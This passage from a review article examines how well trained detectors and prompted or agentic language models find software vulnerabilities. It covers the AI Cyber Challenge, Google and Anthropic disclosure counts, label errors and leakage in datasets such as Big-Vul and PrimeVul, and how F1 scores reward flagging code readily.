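CLEAR also does not show that agents beat training in general. Reva, Lbath and Amini's small trained probe, had about the same net score as CLEAR with GPT-5 mini on nearly the same pairs, though the underlying language models differ. Pinzger and colleagues' repository-searching agent got fewer than half of its PrimeVul pairs right, even with Claude Opus 5.5. Agents do better on paired tests than the older trained detectors, but their scores are not high enough to settle the argument. Supporters of this view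 rely more on the vulnerabilities agents have found in real software.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the event, describes it as the largest competition so far for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew how many there were to find.

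In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and repaired 43 of them. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and repaired 25%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws, six in C and twelve in Java, and supplied patches for eleven. The OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, later reported 27 confirmed real flaws.

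The 86% is the combined result of all seven systems, so any single system may have found far fewer flaws. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that survived years of review. The result also wasn't due to language models alone. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing and language models at $359,000, including $82,000 for the language models. That came to about $152 per successful submission.

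### Counts from Google and Anthropic

Big Sleep is an agent from Google DeepMind and Google's security team Project Zero. Its first published batch contained 20 previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source programs, including FFmpeg and ImageMagick (Techzine, *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*). A Google spokesperson said that the agent had found and reproduced each flaw by itself, and that a human expert checked the reports before Google sent them (Dataconomy, 2025).

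In early 2026, Google built another agent, based on its Gemini models, to search the Chrome browser's code. The Chrome team then fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. Paganini (2026), in *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*, credits AI with finding them, but the figure covers every security bug the team fixed, however it was found. The sudden jump still suggests that the agent contributed a great deal. Korda and Evron mention a similar agent from OpenAI, Aardvark.

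Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. Its Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview, have been searching open-source software under a programme called Project Glasswing. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
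| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The reports went to 680 projects. In late May, Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The security writer Bruce Schneier complained soon afterwards that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details (2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Since then, the share of reported flaws with a known patch has risen from 6% to 12%, and Anthropic now publishes details once a disclosure period ends.

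### What "confirmed" means

The firms judged 94.2% of the reviewed findings valid, but that rate can't be applied to all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic prioritises critical and serious findings and the reviewed ones are not a random sample. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate also includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. In addition, 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without the outside check. The models' severity ratings are less reliable than their detection. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated serious or critical. Anthropic reported that 90.6% were valid but that only 62.4% deserved one of those two ratings.

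Maintainers can have a much stricter definition of a "valid" finding than the firms do. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looks at 34 published reports that Anthropic's free scanning service produced about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor ones and had yet to assess nine. Curl is an unusually hard case, since people and tools have searched it for years. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) recounts an earlier Mythos scan of its 178,000 lines that led to a single vulnerability. Even so, the 34 reports show how much reviewing can remain after an agent has finished.

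VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, found 442 CVEs that it could trace to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026 up to early November. That is still far more flaws than any of the experiments with single functions found. The count also understates the programme's output, because maintainers often fix a flaw without requesting a CVE. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious or critical CVEs in June 2026, some 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing fits a large effect of AI, but the total doesn't separate the flaws that agents found from the rest.

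The number of patches is the most reliable figure, because a maintainer who changes the code has normally accepted that something was wrong. But patches arrive late, so 629 is a minimum.

### What the agents missed

None of the laboratories' counts shows what share of the flaws an agent missed. Korda and Evron chose not to measure this for OpenAnt because existing collections contain many logic errors and breaches of specifications, which OpenAnt isn't designed to find. That is a fair objection to using the full collections, but they could have measured recall on the kinds of flaw that OpenAnt does target.

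OpenAnt's filters may discard real flaws. The stage 2 program recognises entry points partly by the conventions of web frameworks, and it discarded 97% of OpenSSL, a cryptographic library that other programs call directly. An attacker limited to a browser also seems a poor model for such a library. OpenAnt ended with one reproduced finding in OpenSSL. The company AISLE says it received credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned in 2025, in a statement that appears in Schneier (2026), *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. OpenAnt may have scanned a later version without those flaws, so the two numbers don't measure its recall. But OpenSSL still had flaws to find, since Anthropic's dashboard lists a further critical one with a 2026 CVE number.

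Benchmarks with a known number of flaws can fill part of this gap. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym rose from under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. However, in CyberGym's main task the agent reproduces a flaw from a description, which someone searching for unknown flaws would not have. The AI Cyber Challenge is better evidence here because its systems had to find the flaws themselves.

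### What a trained detector would have found

The counts also lack a comparison, because neither Google nor Anthropic reports running a trained detector on the same code and paying people to check its alarms as carefully. LineVul might also have found some of these flaws if six security firms had reviewed its output.

Supporters of agents can reply that no trained function-level detector has a comparable public record, and the published studies seem to support this. The evidence for Devign, ReVeal, IVDetect, LineVul and SVulD consists mainly of scores on labelled functions. VulDeePecker did report four flaws in real products that were missing from the US vulnerability database, but the vendors had already fixed them without announcing it, and VulDeePecker classifies extracts of code instead of whole functions. The reply can't be proved, because a CVE record need not name the tool that found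 the flaw, and a company could have used a trained classifier without telling anyone.

Part of the difference must come from effort. DARPA paid the top three teams $8.5 million in prizes, and Anthropic engaged six outside firms, whereas academic groups mostly stopped once they had their test scores. But effort can't easily explain all of it. A function-level detector produces a probability or a label, and someone still has to work out what the flaw is and whether an attacker can reach it. Agents do much of that work, so people can accomplish more in the same number of hours.

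Researchers could compare agents and trained detectors directly, because DARPA promised to release the competition's challenges and records. They could run a trained detector over the same code and see how high it ranks the functions with the 63 planted flaws. This would probably take less than a day at the speed Ni and colleagues measured for LineVul, about 120 functions a second on one graphics card. If the ranking were good, an agent could start with the functions at the top. OpenAnt currently uses an exploring agent to make that selection in stage 3, which accounted for 73% of the $1,461 spent on the eight projects.

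## Whether the test sets can decide the question

Without such a comparison, the dispute between trained detectors and prompted models rests mainly on datasets of labelled functions. Researchers often use different datasets and split them differently, and Kaniewski and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to compare models fairly. In the popular datasets, many labels are also wrong, some test functions appear in the training data, language models may have seen the code before, and each function comes without the code around it. Each of these faults can help one kind of detector more than the other.

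### Wrong labels

Most datasets label a function as vulnerable if a security-fix commit changed it. Suppose one such commit adds the length check to `read_name`, edits four callers to handle the new error code, and reformats a neighbouring function. These datasets would label all six functions vulnerable, although only `read_name` had the flaw.

Some commits have nothing to do with security. The Devign team searched for commits by keyword and had people check the results, but Ding and colleagues still found commits in its data that only measured memory use or moved code.

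Three teams have estimated how many of the "vulnerable" labels are right. Ding and colleagues had three people check 50 functions per dataset, but took their figures for Big-Vul and DiverseVul from an earlier check by DiverseVul's creators. For *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), Croft, Babar and Kholoosi had two raters check 70 functions per dataset. For *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), Risse, Liu and Böhme had two security researchers check 100 per dataset. The table gives the share of correct labels.

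| Dataset | Ding and colleagues | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 24% | 80% | 47% |
| Big-Vul | 25% | 54% | 39% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | not checked | 65% |
| D2A | not checked | 29% | not checked |
| SVEN | 94% | not checked | not checked |

Croft and colleagues found that 20 to 71% of the labels in real-world datasets were wrong. The worst dataset was D2A, which labels code as vulnerable if a static analyser's warning about it disappears after a bug fix. SVEN is the most accurate because its creators checked every function by hand, but it has only 803 vulnerable functions.

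With samples of this size, sampling error can't explain why the estimates for Devign range from 24% to 80%. The teams also defined a correct label differently. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the changed lines had to do with the reported flaw, and they could accept a function that only calls a vulnerable one. Ding and colleagues required the function to be a security risk by itself. For example, they rejected `wma_decode_init` in FFmpeg because the flaw was in a function it calls. Croft and colleagues checked only functions labelled vulnerable, so Risse and colleagues are mistaken when they suggest that the 80% also covers functions labelled benign.

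The teams also disagreed about which commits fix a security flaw. In their samples from Devign, Croft and colleagues judged about 7% of the functions mislabeled because the commit did not fix one, while Risse and colleagues put the figure at 27%. Ding and colleagues judged 58% of their sample irrelevant to security, mostly for the same reason. Even by the lowest estimate, though, nearly half of the functions labeled vulnerable in Big-Vul are mislabeled.

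### What a perfect detector would score

A detector that made no mistakes would do badly on such data. If only a share *a* of the functions labelled vulnerable really are, it would flag only those. Its precision would be 100% and its recall *a*, so its F1 would be

2*a* / (1 + *a*)

assuming that the benign labels are right. For Big-Vul, this gives 0.40 with the lowest estimate of label accuracy, 0.56 with the middle one and 0.70 with the highest. Yet the best published F1 that Risse and colleagues found for Big-Vul is 0.96. A detector can only score that high if it also flags many functions that were never vulnerable.

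Wrong labels in a test set favour trained detectors. A trained detector can learn to reproduce the errors because its training data contain them too, whereas a model prompted without examples has no information about which harmless functions the dataset labels as vulnerable.

An experiment by Croft and colleagues supports this explanation. They ran LineVul on the functions they had checked, all of which were labelled "vulnerable", so by the original labels every function it flagged was a correct detection. By the corrected labels, precision was about 71% on Devign, 50% on Big-Vul and 20% on D2A, each slightly below the share of correct labels in the sample. LineVul was therefore at least as likely to flag a mislabelled function as a truly vulnerable one.

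A classifier can reproduce many of the labels in some test sets without reading the code in order. Risse and colleagues trained a gradient boosting classifier, which adds up many small decision trees, only on how often each word occurs in a function. Such a classifier can't tell whether a length check comes before or after the copy it should protect. Its F1 on Big-Vul was 0.86, after half an hour of training and testing on a laptop. On Devign its accuracy was 63%, compared with 68% for the best published detector and 52% for labelling every function benign. Word counts predicted the labels much less well on DiverseVul, where the classifier's F1 was 0.11, against 0.48 for CodeT5. As Risse and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't prove that published detectors use the same shortcuts, but they show that a high score on Big-Vul is possible without any understanding of the flaw.

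Benign labels can be wrong too. Big-Vul contains some identical functions with opposite labels, and Croft and colleagues traced these to flaws that nobody had reported when the first copy entered the data. Correctly flagging that first copy would count as a false positive.

### Copies and time order

The same function can appear in both the training and test sets because programmers copy code and datasets often include several versions of the same project. After removing spaces and line breaks, Ding and colleagues found that 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes also appeared in the training data, as did 12.7% in Big-Vul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign. A trained detector can classify these functions by memorizing their labels. A prompted model can also benefit from the copies if a search adds the matching training function to its prompt, but not if the prompt contains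 no examples.

Croft and colleagues also looked for near-copies, including functions that differ in a few statements. They then removed every function from LineVul's test set that had a near-copy in the training data. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the predictions are unrelated to the labels.

| Dataset | Functions with a near-copy | MCC with copies | MCC without copies |
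|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 17% | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Devign | 10% | 0.284 | 0.244 |
| Juliet | 84% | 0.909 | 0.814 |
| D2A | 98% | 0.774 | 0.141 |

Nearly all of the apparent skill on D2A came from copies, but LineVul's score on Big-Vul didn't change. Copies are therefore a poor explanation for the high scores on Big-Vul, even though the dataset has many of them.

Random splits cause a related problem, because a detector may train on the repaired version of a function from 2019 and then be tested on the vulnerable version from 2018. Developers also tend to repair the same mistake in several places in one commit, and a random split spreads those functions across the training and test sets. Someone using the detector on new code doesn't yet have such repairs to train it on.

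There is little evidence on how much a random split adds to a detector's score. Croft and colleagues sorted the functions by date, divided them into ten equal parts, trained LineVul on the oldest four and tested it separately on each of the newest five. Its performance was not significantly worse on the later test sets than on the earlier ones. This suggests that a detector doesn't quickly become less accurate on newer code, but it doesn't show the effect of a random split, because all five test sets were newer than the training data.

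### How PrimeVul avoids these faults

Ding and colleagues designed PrimeVul to remove wrong labels, copies and leaks from the future together. They built it in four steps:

1. They merged the security-related commits of Big-Vul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul. They left out Devign because so many of its commits were unrelated to security.
2. They stripped spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function and computed a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts. They discarded functions that a commit had only reformatted, and all but one of each set of copies.
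3. They labelled a function vulnerable if it was the only one that the commit changed. They also did so if the description in the US National Vulnerability Database names the function, or names its file and the commit changed no other function there. The repaired versions and the unchanged functions became the benign examples.
4. They sorted the commits by date. The oldest 80% went into the training set, the next 10% into the validation set and the newest 10% into the test set, with all functions from one commit kept together.

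The resulting dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions from 755 projects. In hand checks, 86% of the labels from the single-function rule were correct, as were 92% of those that rely on the database. These rates are close to SVEN's, and the dataset has almost 17 times as many vulnerable C and C++ functions as SVEN.

The hash used to clean PrimeVul catches exact copies but not near-copies with a renamed variable. The labelling rules also favour flaws with a small, local repair, since a fix that changes many functions qualifies only if the database description identifies one of them. So although PrimeVul is more reliable than Big-Vul, it probably covers a narrower range of flaws.

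### The fall from Big-Vul to PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues then fine-tuned five models on each dataset to see how reliable the old scores were. The table shows F1 in per cent.

| Model | Trained and tested on Big-Vul | Trained on Big-Vul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 64.9 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| CodeBERT | 62.9 | 4.5 | 20.9 |
| UniXcoder | 65.5 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
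| StarCoder2 | 68.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 19.6 |

StarCoder2, an open code model with 7 billion parameters, had the best F1 score on Big-Vul, but its score fell from 68.3% there to 3.1% on PrimeVul. Its accuracy and F1 together imply that it found only about 12 of the 695 vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's test set. After training on PrimeVul, it found about 85 and raised about 160 false alarms.

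A small part of the fall is due to the base rate. About 5.8% of the functions in Big-Vul are labelled vulnerable, compared with 2.7% in PrimeVul's test set. If StarCoder2 had kept the same recall and false positive rate, its F1 would have dropped only to about 56%. Copies can't account for much of the rest if LineVul's result on Big-Vul applies here too. The labels are a more likely cause, because a detector trained on Big-Vul learns to recognise functions that security fixes tend to touch, and many of those aren't labelled vulnerable in PrimeVul. But the labels, the dates and the mix of projects changed at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

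The collapse discredits trained detectors' high scores on Big-Vul, but it does not show that prompted models are better. To save money, Ding and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only on PrimeVul's pairs, where both models also did poorly. Ouchebara and Dupont's experiments with Llama-3.1 allow a more direct comparison because they cover both datasets. CodeBERT beat the best prompt on both, though its lead on PrimeVul was less than half its lead on Big-Vul.

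### Code that language models may have seen before

Splitting a dataset by date keeps the test functions out of a trained detector's training data, but not out of the training data of a language model whose training ended years after the newest test function. Companies train these models on public code and security writing, which may include the flawed function, its fix, the CVE entry that explains it, and even the labeled dataset. PrimeVul draws on four datasets that existed by 2023, so most current models could have been trained on all of its test functions.

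Korda and Evron cite an analysis of general programming benchmarks in which models passed leaked tasks up to 4.9 times as often as other tasks. No one seems to have measured this for vulnerability datasets. The closest substitute is a test on newer flaws, such as the one Shu and colleagues ran with their instruction-tuned GPT-4o. The model's line-level score was lower on the newer flaws, which could mean that it had memorized the older repairs or that the newer flaws were harder. Testing a detector trained on neither group could have helped to settle this, because it should do worse on the newer flaws only if they are harder.

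Nobody outside the companies can search the training data of closed models, and developers of open models often release the weights without the data. Asking a model to recite a function is a weak test of whether the function was in its training data, since training on text can improve a model's answers even if the model can't repeat that text word for word.

Exposure to the test functions during training favours prompted models and fine-tuned language models. CodeBERT gains little from it, because its pretraining in 2020 used no vulnerability labels and no C code. Exposure can't explain low scores, however. GPT-4o did no better than chance on the functions of Shu and colleagues when prompted without examples, so anything it had memorised helped little. The problem is more serious for the newest models. If one of them does well on functions from 2019, a reader can't tell how much of the score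 comes from analysis and how much from memorisation.

### Functions without their callers

Even if the labels were correct and the models had not seen the code, `read_name` would still be a problem, because its safety depends on what its callers do. Function-level detection ignores the callers. Risse and colleagues found that 88% of the 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection published in leading venues from 2020 to 2024 used this approach.

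Risse and colleagues examined how often a function's text is enough to reveal a vulnerability. They had already checked 300 functions for label errors, 100 each from Big-Vul, Devign and DiverseVul, and found that 151 were truly vulnerable. Two researchers then judged whether someone could recognise each of these 151 flaws without any code from outside the function. They concluded that no one could in any of the cases. They had agreed on 98% of these judgments before discussing the rest.

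One example is a function in TensorFlow Lite that divides by its argument `num_splits`. The program crashes if a caller passes zero, but you can't tell from the function alone whether any caller can. Most of the other flaws also depended on an argument or on the behaviour of another function. A few depended on global variables, type declarations or the system the program runs on.

Risse and colleagues also examined 90 functions labelled benign, 30 from each dataset. For 82 of them, they could invent surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable. They conclude that function-level tests can't soundly measure vulnerability detection.

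None of the 151 real flaws examined could be recognised with certainty from the function alone, so the proportion that can be in these datasets is probably below about 2%. Certainty is a strict standard, though, and the text can still provide some evidence. For example, a function that divides by an unchecked argument is riskier than one that checks it first. The test of the benign functions is also easy to fail, because many C functions crash if a caller passes them a null pointer, as one of the invented contexts does.

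Missing context probably favours trained detectors. They can still use patterns in their training data, such as how often similar functions needed a fix. A prompted model that reasons about the code has to guess what the missing parts do, and a sensible guess can count as an error.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*. A function called `enl_ipc_get` stored a message's length in a variable too small for messages over 64 kilobytes, so the program reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. The repair uses a larger type. When GPT-4o was given only the repaired function, it reported that the call to `erealloc`, which reserves the memory, might fail and return a null pointer. In this project, `erealloc` ends the program when it fails, so this can't happen. The test counts GPT-4o's answer as a false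 alarm, although a human expert given only the same function might have answered the same way.

### Whether context helps prompted models

Li and colleagues built a dataset of 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched programs, each with related code such as the functions called and the type declarations. They tested 13 language models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. The best, DeepSeek-R1, reached an accuracy of 67% and a precision of nearly 80%. These figures imply that it found somewhat less than half of the vulnerabilities but seldom flagged patched code.

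They take this as proof that earlier tests underestimated language models, but the 67% reflects a change in scoring as well as the extra code. A second model checked whether each explanation identified the real cause of the flaw and whether it treated a patched flaw as still present. A model that reported an unrelated flaw in patched code was therefore not necessarily marked wrong, whereas an ordinary paired test would count that as an error.

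In *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025) kept the scoring the same and varied only how the model got its context. Their dataset, JitVul, links 879 pairs from PrimeVul to the full repositories. In the first set-up, the model saw only the function. In the second, the prompt also contained the five callers and called functions whose text was most similar to the function's. In the third, the model was an agent that could look up callers, called functions and definitions as needed. The table shows pair-correct rates in per cent.

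| Model and prompt | Function only | With five related functions | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, plain | 3.4 | 2.1 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, step by step | 3.4 | 4.9 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, solved examples | 7.6 | 7.3 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, both | 11.8 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.0 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o, solved examples | 4.4 | 2.4 | 18.9 |
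| GPT-4o, both | 17.6 | 18.8 | 18.9 |

Adding related functions to the prompt made no consistent difference. The agents did better with every prompt, and Yildiz and colleagues conclude that the agents are better at distinguishing vulnerable functions from their repaired versions. This is doubtful, because precision stayed around 50% for all three set-ups. On balanced data, a precision of 50% means a detector flags as many repaired functions as vulnerable ones, so its net score is zero. The agents gave the two versions different verdicts more often, but they seem to have been wrong nearly as often as right.

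The way the related functions were chosen may explain why they didn't help. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw from JitVul in which a function uses a pointer without checking whether it is null. The pointer comes from a memory function that returns null when the requested size is zero. A model must be given that memory function to find the flaw, but the vulnerable function directly calls or is called by 67 functions, and a search for similar text could easily miss it.

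ChainVul therefore selects the context for each flaw individually. For 1,000 vulnerabilities, a language model read the CVE entry, the repair and related discussions, then used a code-analysis tool to trace the statements that cause the flaw. In 59.7% of cases, the trace extended beyond the code that the repair changed. The resulting context is short, with a median of about 2,200 tokens, and contained 97.4% of the statements that human checkers considered essential.

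Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5-27B and two modes of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 300 of the vulnerabilities. In the roughly 180 cases where the chosen context went beyond the changed code, it raised the pair-correct rate by 5.9 to 15.8 points and F1 by 7.5 to 13.0 points. With so few cases, the smallest gains could be due to chance, but the largest are too big for that. The scores are rough because GPT-5.5 decided whether each report described the right flaw, and it agreed with human judges on only 66 to 78% of reports, depending on which model wrote them. The models ranked in the same order when humans judged a smaller sample.

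This is the best evidence that prompted models improve with the right context, but the context, like Phoenix's contracts, came from someone who already knew the flaw. This objection is less serious for agents. In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues hid everything in the repository except the relevant code and told the agents where to look, and the agents did only slightly better than with the whole repository. When agents missed a flaw, they had mostly reached the right code and then misjudged it. They had read 87% of the essential statements for the flaws they missed, compared with 96% for those they found.

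Some newer benchmarks test more than whether a model correctly labels code as vulnerable or safe. According to Sun and colleagues, SecVulEval, a 2025 benchmark for C and C++, also checks where a model locates the flaw and how it reasons. They consider its requirement for matching reasoning too strict, because a model can trace the same flaw forwards from its cause or backwards from its effect.

None of the experiments on JitVul, ChainVul and the 2,000 pairs of Li and colleagues included a trained detector. The experiments suggest that function-only tests underestimate prompted models, but they can't show whether context would change how those models rank against trained detectors. CodeBERT would be at a disadvantage in a test with context because it accepts only 512 tokens, less than a quarter of ChainVul's median context. Reva doesn't have this limit, but the extra context in its prompt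 made little difference to its accuracy.

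## Whether the scores measure detection or readiness to raise an alarm

Even with better labels and more context, some scores would still depend heavily on a detector's flag rate, the share of functions it calls vulnerable, correctly or not. If two detectors are equally good at telling vulnerable code from safe code, the one that flags more functions can get a much higher score.

### A detector that never reads the code

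To measure this effect, Cichoń and Dmitruk compared 68 language models with a null model, an imaginary detector that flags every function with the same probability *p*, whatever the code. In a paired test, it flags the vulnerable version with probability *p* and clears the repaired version with probability 1 − *p*, so it gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*). It is equally likely to reverse the pair by clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the repaired one. Its net score, the pair-correct rate minus the share of reversed pairs, is therefore zero for every *p*.

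Its F1 is not. On balanced data, half of its alarms are justified, so its precision is ½, and its recall is *p*. That gives

F1 = 2 × ½ × *p* / (½ + *p*) = 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*)

which rises with every increase in *p* and reaches 0.67 when the detector flags everything. The table shows what to expect on 100 pairs from a cautious null model and an eager one.

| | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 21 | 9 |
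| Both flagged | 9 | 81 |
| Both cleared | 49 | 1 |
| Reversed | 21 | 9 |
| Net score | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

The eager version has a much higher F1, and the cautious version gets more than twice as many pairs right, but neither difference reflects skill. The pair-correct rate peaks at 25% when *p* = 0.5, so a coin toss scores higher than 65 of the 68 models on that measure.

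The net score equals recall minus the false positive rate, so anyone can also compute it for a test with unrelated benign functions. In a paired test, recall is the share of pairs with both right plus the share with both flagged, and the false positive rate is the share reversed plus the share with both flagged. The share with both flagged cancels in the subtraction, leaving the net score. Medical statisticians know this score as Youden's index.

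With *s* for the net score and *p* for the overall flag rate, the F1 of any detector on balanced data is

F1 = (2*p* + *s*) / (1 + 2*p*)

The term 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*) is the F1 the null model would get, and *s* / (1 + 2*p*) is what the detector adds by telling the functions apart. For a detector that flags half of the functions, a net score of 10 points adds only 0.05 to F1. Raising the flag rate from 0.3 to 0.9 adds 0.27 to the null model's F1.

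### Sixty-eight models and one prompt

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models. They accessed seven through an API and tested them on six sets of pairs. Five of the sets were published benchmarks, including PrimeVul and JitVul, from which they drew up to 200 pairs each. They assembled the sixth from PrimeVul, flaws that automated testing had found in open-source projects, and other security fixes, and drew 1,000 pairs from it. The other 61 were open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, which they ran themselves on the same 1,000 pairs. Every model received the same prompt, which asked for a verdict on the first line and a short justification. Each model judged each function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

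Over the 42 combinations of API model and benchmark, F1 closely followed the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Its correlation with the pair-correct rate was 0.16, which could be due to chance. The table shows results for four of the models on the 1,000 pairs. The net score is in points and the other figures are in per cent. The last column is the F1 of a null model with the same flag rate, calculated from the formula above.

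| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Flag rate | Net score | F1 | F1 from flag rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 63 | 15.8 | 62.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 88 | 9.2 | 67.2 | 63.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 68 | 21.7 | 66.7 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 60 | 9.5 | 59.0 | 54.7 |

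GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 of the four but the lowest net score. A detector that flagged 88% of functions at random would have an F1 about 3 points lower.

The pair-correct rate is misleading in a different way, because inconsistent answers raise it. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also got 112 pairs backwards, compared with 19 for Opus. The net score cancels out this effect and puts Opus 6 points ahead.

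The 95% interval of the net score includes zero for 37 of the 68 models, all of them open. With 1,000 pairs, the intervals extend up to 4 points on either side of the score, so some of these models may have a little skill that the test was too small to detect. Thirty other models scored reliably above zero, between 3 and 22 points, and one scored reliably below.

Most of the models still differ from the null model, because their two verdicts on a pair are not independent. Qwen3-Coder flagged 48% of the functions. If it had judged the two versions of each pair independently, it would have flagged both in 23% of pairs and cleared both in 27%. It actually flagged both in 41% and cleared both in 45%. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that 64 of the 68 models gave both versions the same verdict more often than they would have by judging them independently, and concluded that the text the versions share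 determines the verdict. The models therefore respond to the code, but hardly to the lines that make it safe. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models recognise what code does rather than what is wrong with it.

Published tests differ in several ways, and the choice of score mattered far more than how the verdict was extracted or how long answers could be. F1 was 29 to 59 points higher than the pair-correct rate. Using a second language model to extract the verdict from the full answer changed the pair-correct rate by 0.1 points for the median model. PrimeVul's published settings stop a model after 1,024 tokens, and at that limit 19% of GPT-5.2's answers had no verdict. Raising the limit to 32,768 tokens improved its pair-correct rate by 2.2 points on 90 pairs, which could be chance.

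The study doesn't show how much better a detector could do. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not ask human experts to judge the pairs, and some of the flaws probably can't be identified from the function alone, so Grok's 22 points could be close to the limit or far below it. All the functions are in C or C++. Because Cichoń and Dmitruk used only one prompt, they also can't separate a model's own readiness to flag code from the effect of the wording. The request to decide "whether it contains a memory-safety or security vulnerability" may itself make a model more likely to report one.

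### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists have long separated these two properties in people who watch for faint signals, such as radar operators. In signal-detection theory, an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a 2026 paper that applies the theory to language models' decisions to act, gives the standard formulas (*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) calls the threshold the criterion):

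d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

H is the recall, F is the false positive rate and z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the evidence for vulnerable and for safe functions, in units of their spread. The threshold, c, is negative for a detector that flags readily and positive for one that flags sparingly.

Applied to the table, the formulas give GPT-5.2 a sensitivity of 0.49 and Claude Opus 4.8 one of 0.42, a difference that could easily be noise. Their thresholds are far apart, at −1.23 and −0.34. By this measure, GPT-5.2's lower net score comes from its readiness to flag. A detector with a given sensitivity gets its best net score with a threshold midway between the two classes, where it reaches

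2Φ(d′/2) − 1

with Φ as the cumulative normal distribution. GPT-5.2 would get about 19 points there instead of 9. So the net score gives nothing to a detector without skill, but it does penalise a skilled one for an extreme threshold. It is still the fairer number for someone who has to use the model as it is, since a prompt offers no precise way to move the threshold. The formulas also assume that the evidence for both classes follows normal curves of equal width, which nobody has checked for these models.

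Training can move the threshold a lot without improving sensitivity. One of the seven security-tuned models in the study was OpenVul, a version of Qwen3-4B trained to detect vulnerabilities. It flagged 96% of the functions, while Qwen3-4B flagged 40%, and its F1 was 0.67, up from 0.50. F1 alone is misleading here, because the net score fell from 10 points to 3, and the sensitivities, 0.25 before training and 0.35 after, are too close to tell apart. None of the seven tuned models had a net score above 5 points, although the study's prompt may not have suited models trained on a different prompt format.

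Zibaeirad and Vieira found the same kind of shift in Linux kernel code. On flaws from 2025, Llama-3.1 flagged 36% of the vulnerable samples. It flagged none after fine-tuning on PrimeVul. After fine-tuning on another dataset, VDISC, it flagged 97%, along with 98% of the repaired versions. General models that they only prompted leaned just as heavily toward one answer. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 91% of both the vulnerable and the repaired samples, while GPT-4.1 mini flagged about 5% and 4%.

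The results for small trained detectors show how misleading F1 can be. On the 96 samples short enough for these detectors, GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT that also uses data flow, had an F1 of 62.5% and LineVul had an F1 of 7.6%, although their accuracies were almost the same, at 50.0% and 49.0%. GraphCodeBERT flagged about 82% of the samples, and flagging samples at random at that rate would give an F1 of about 62%.

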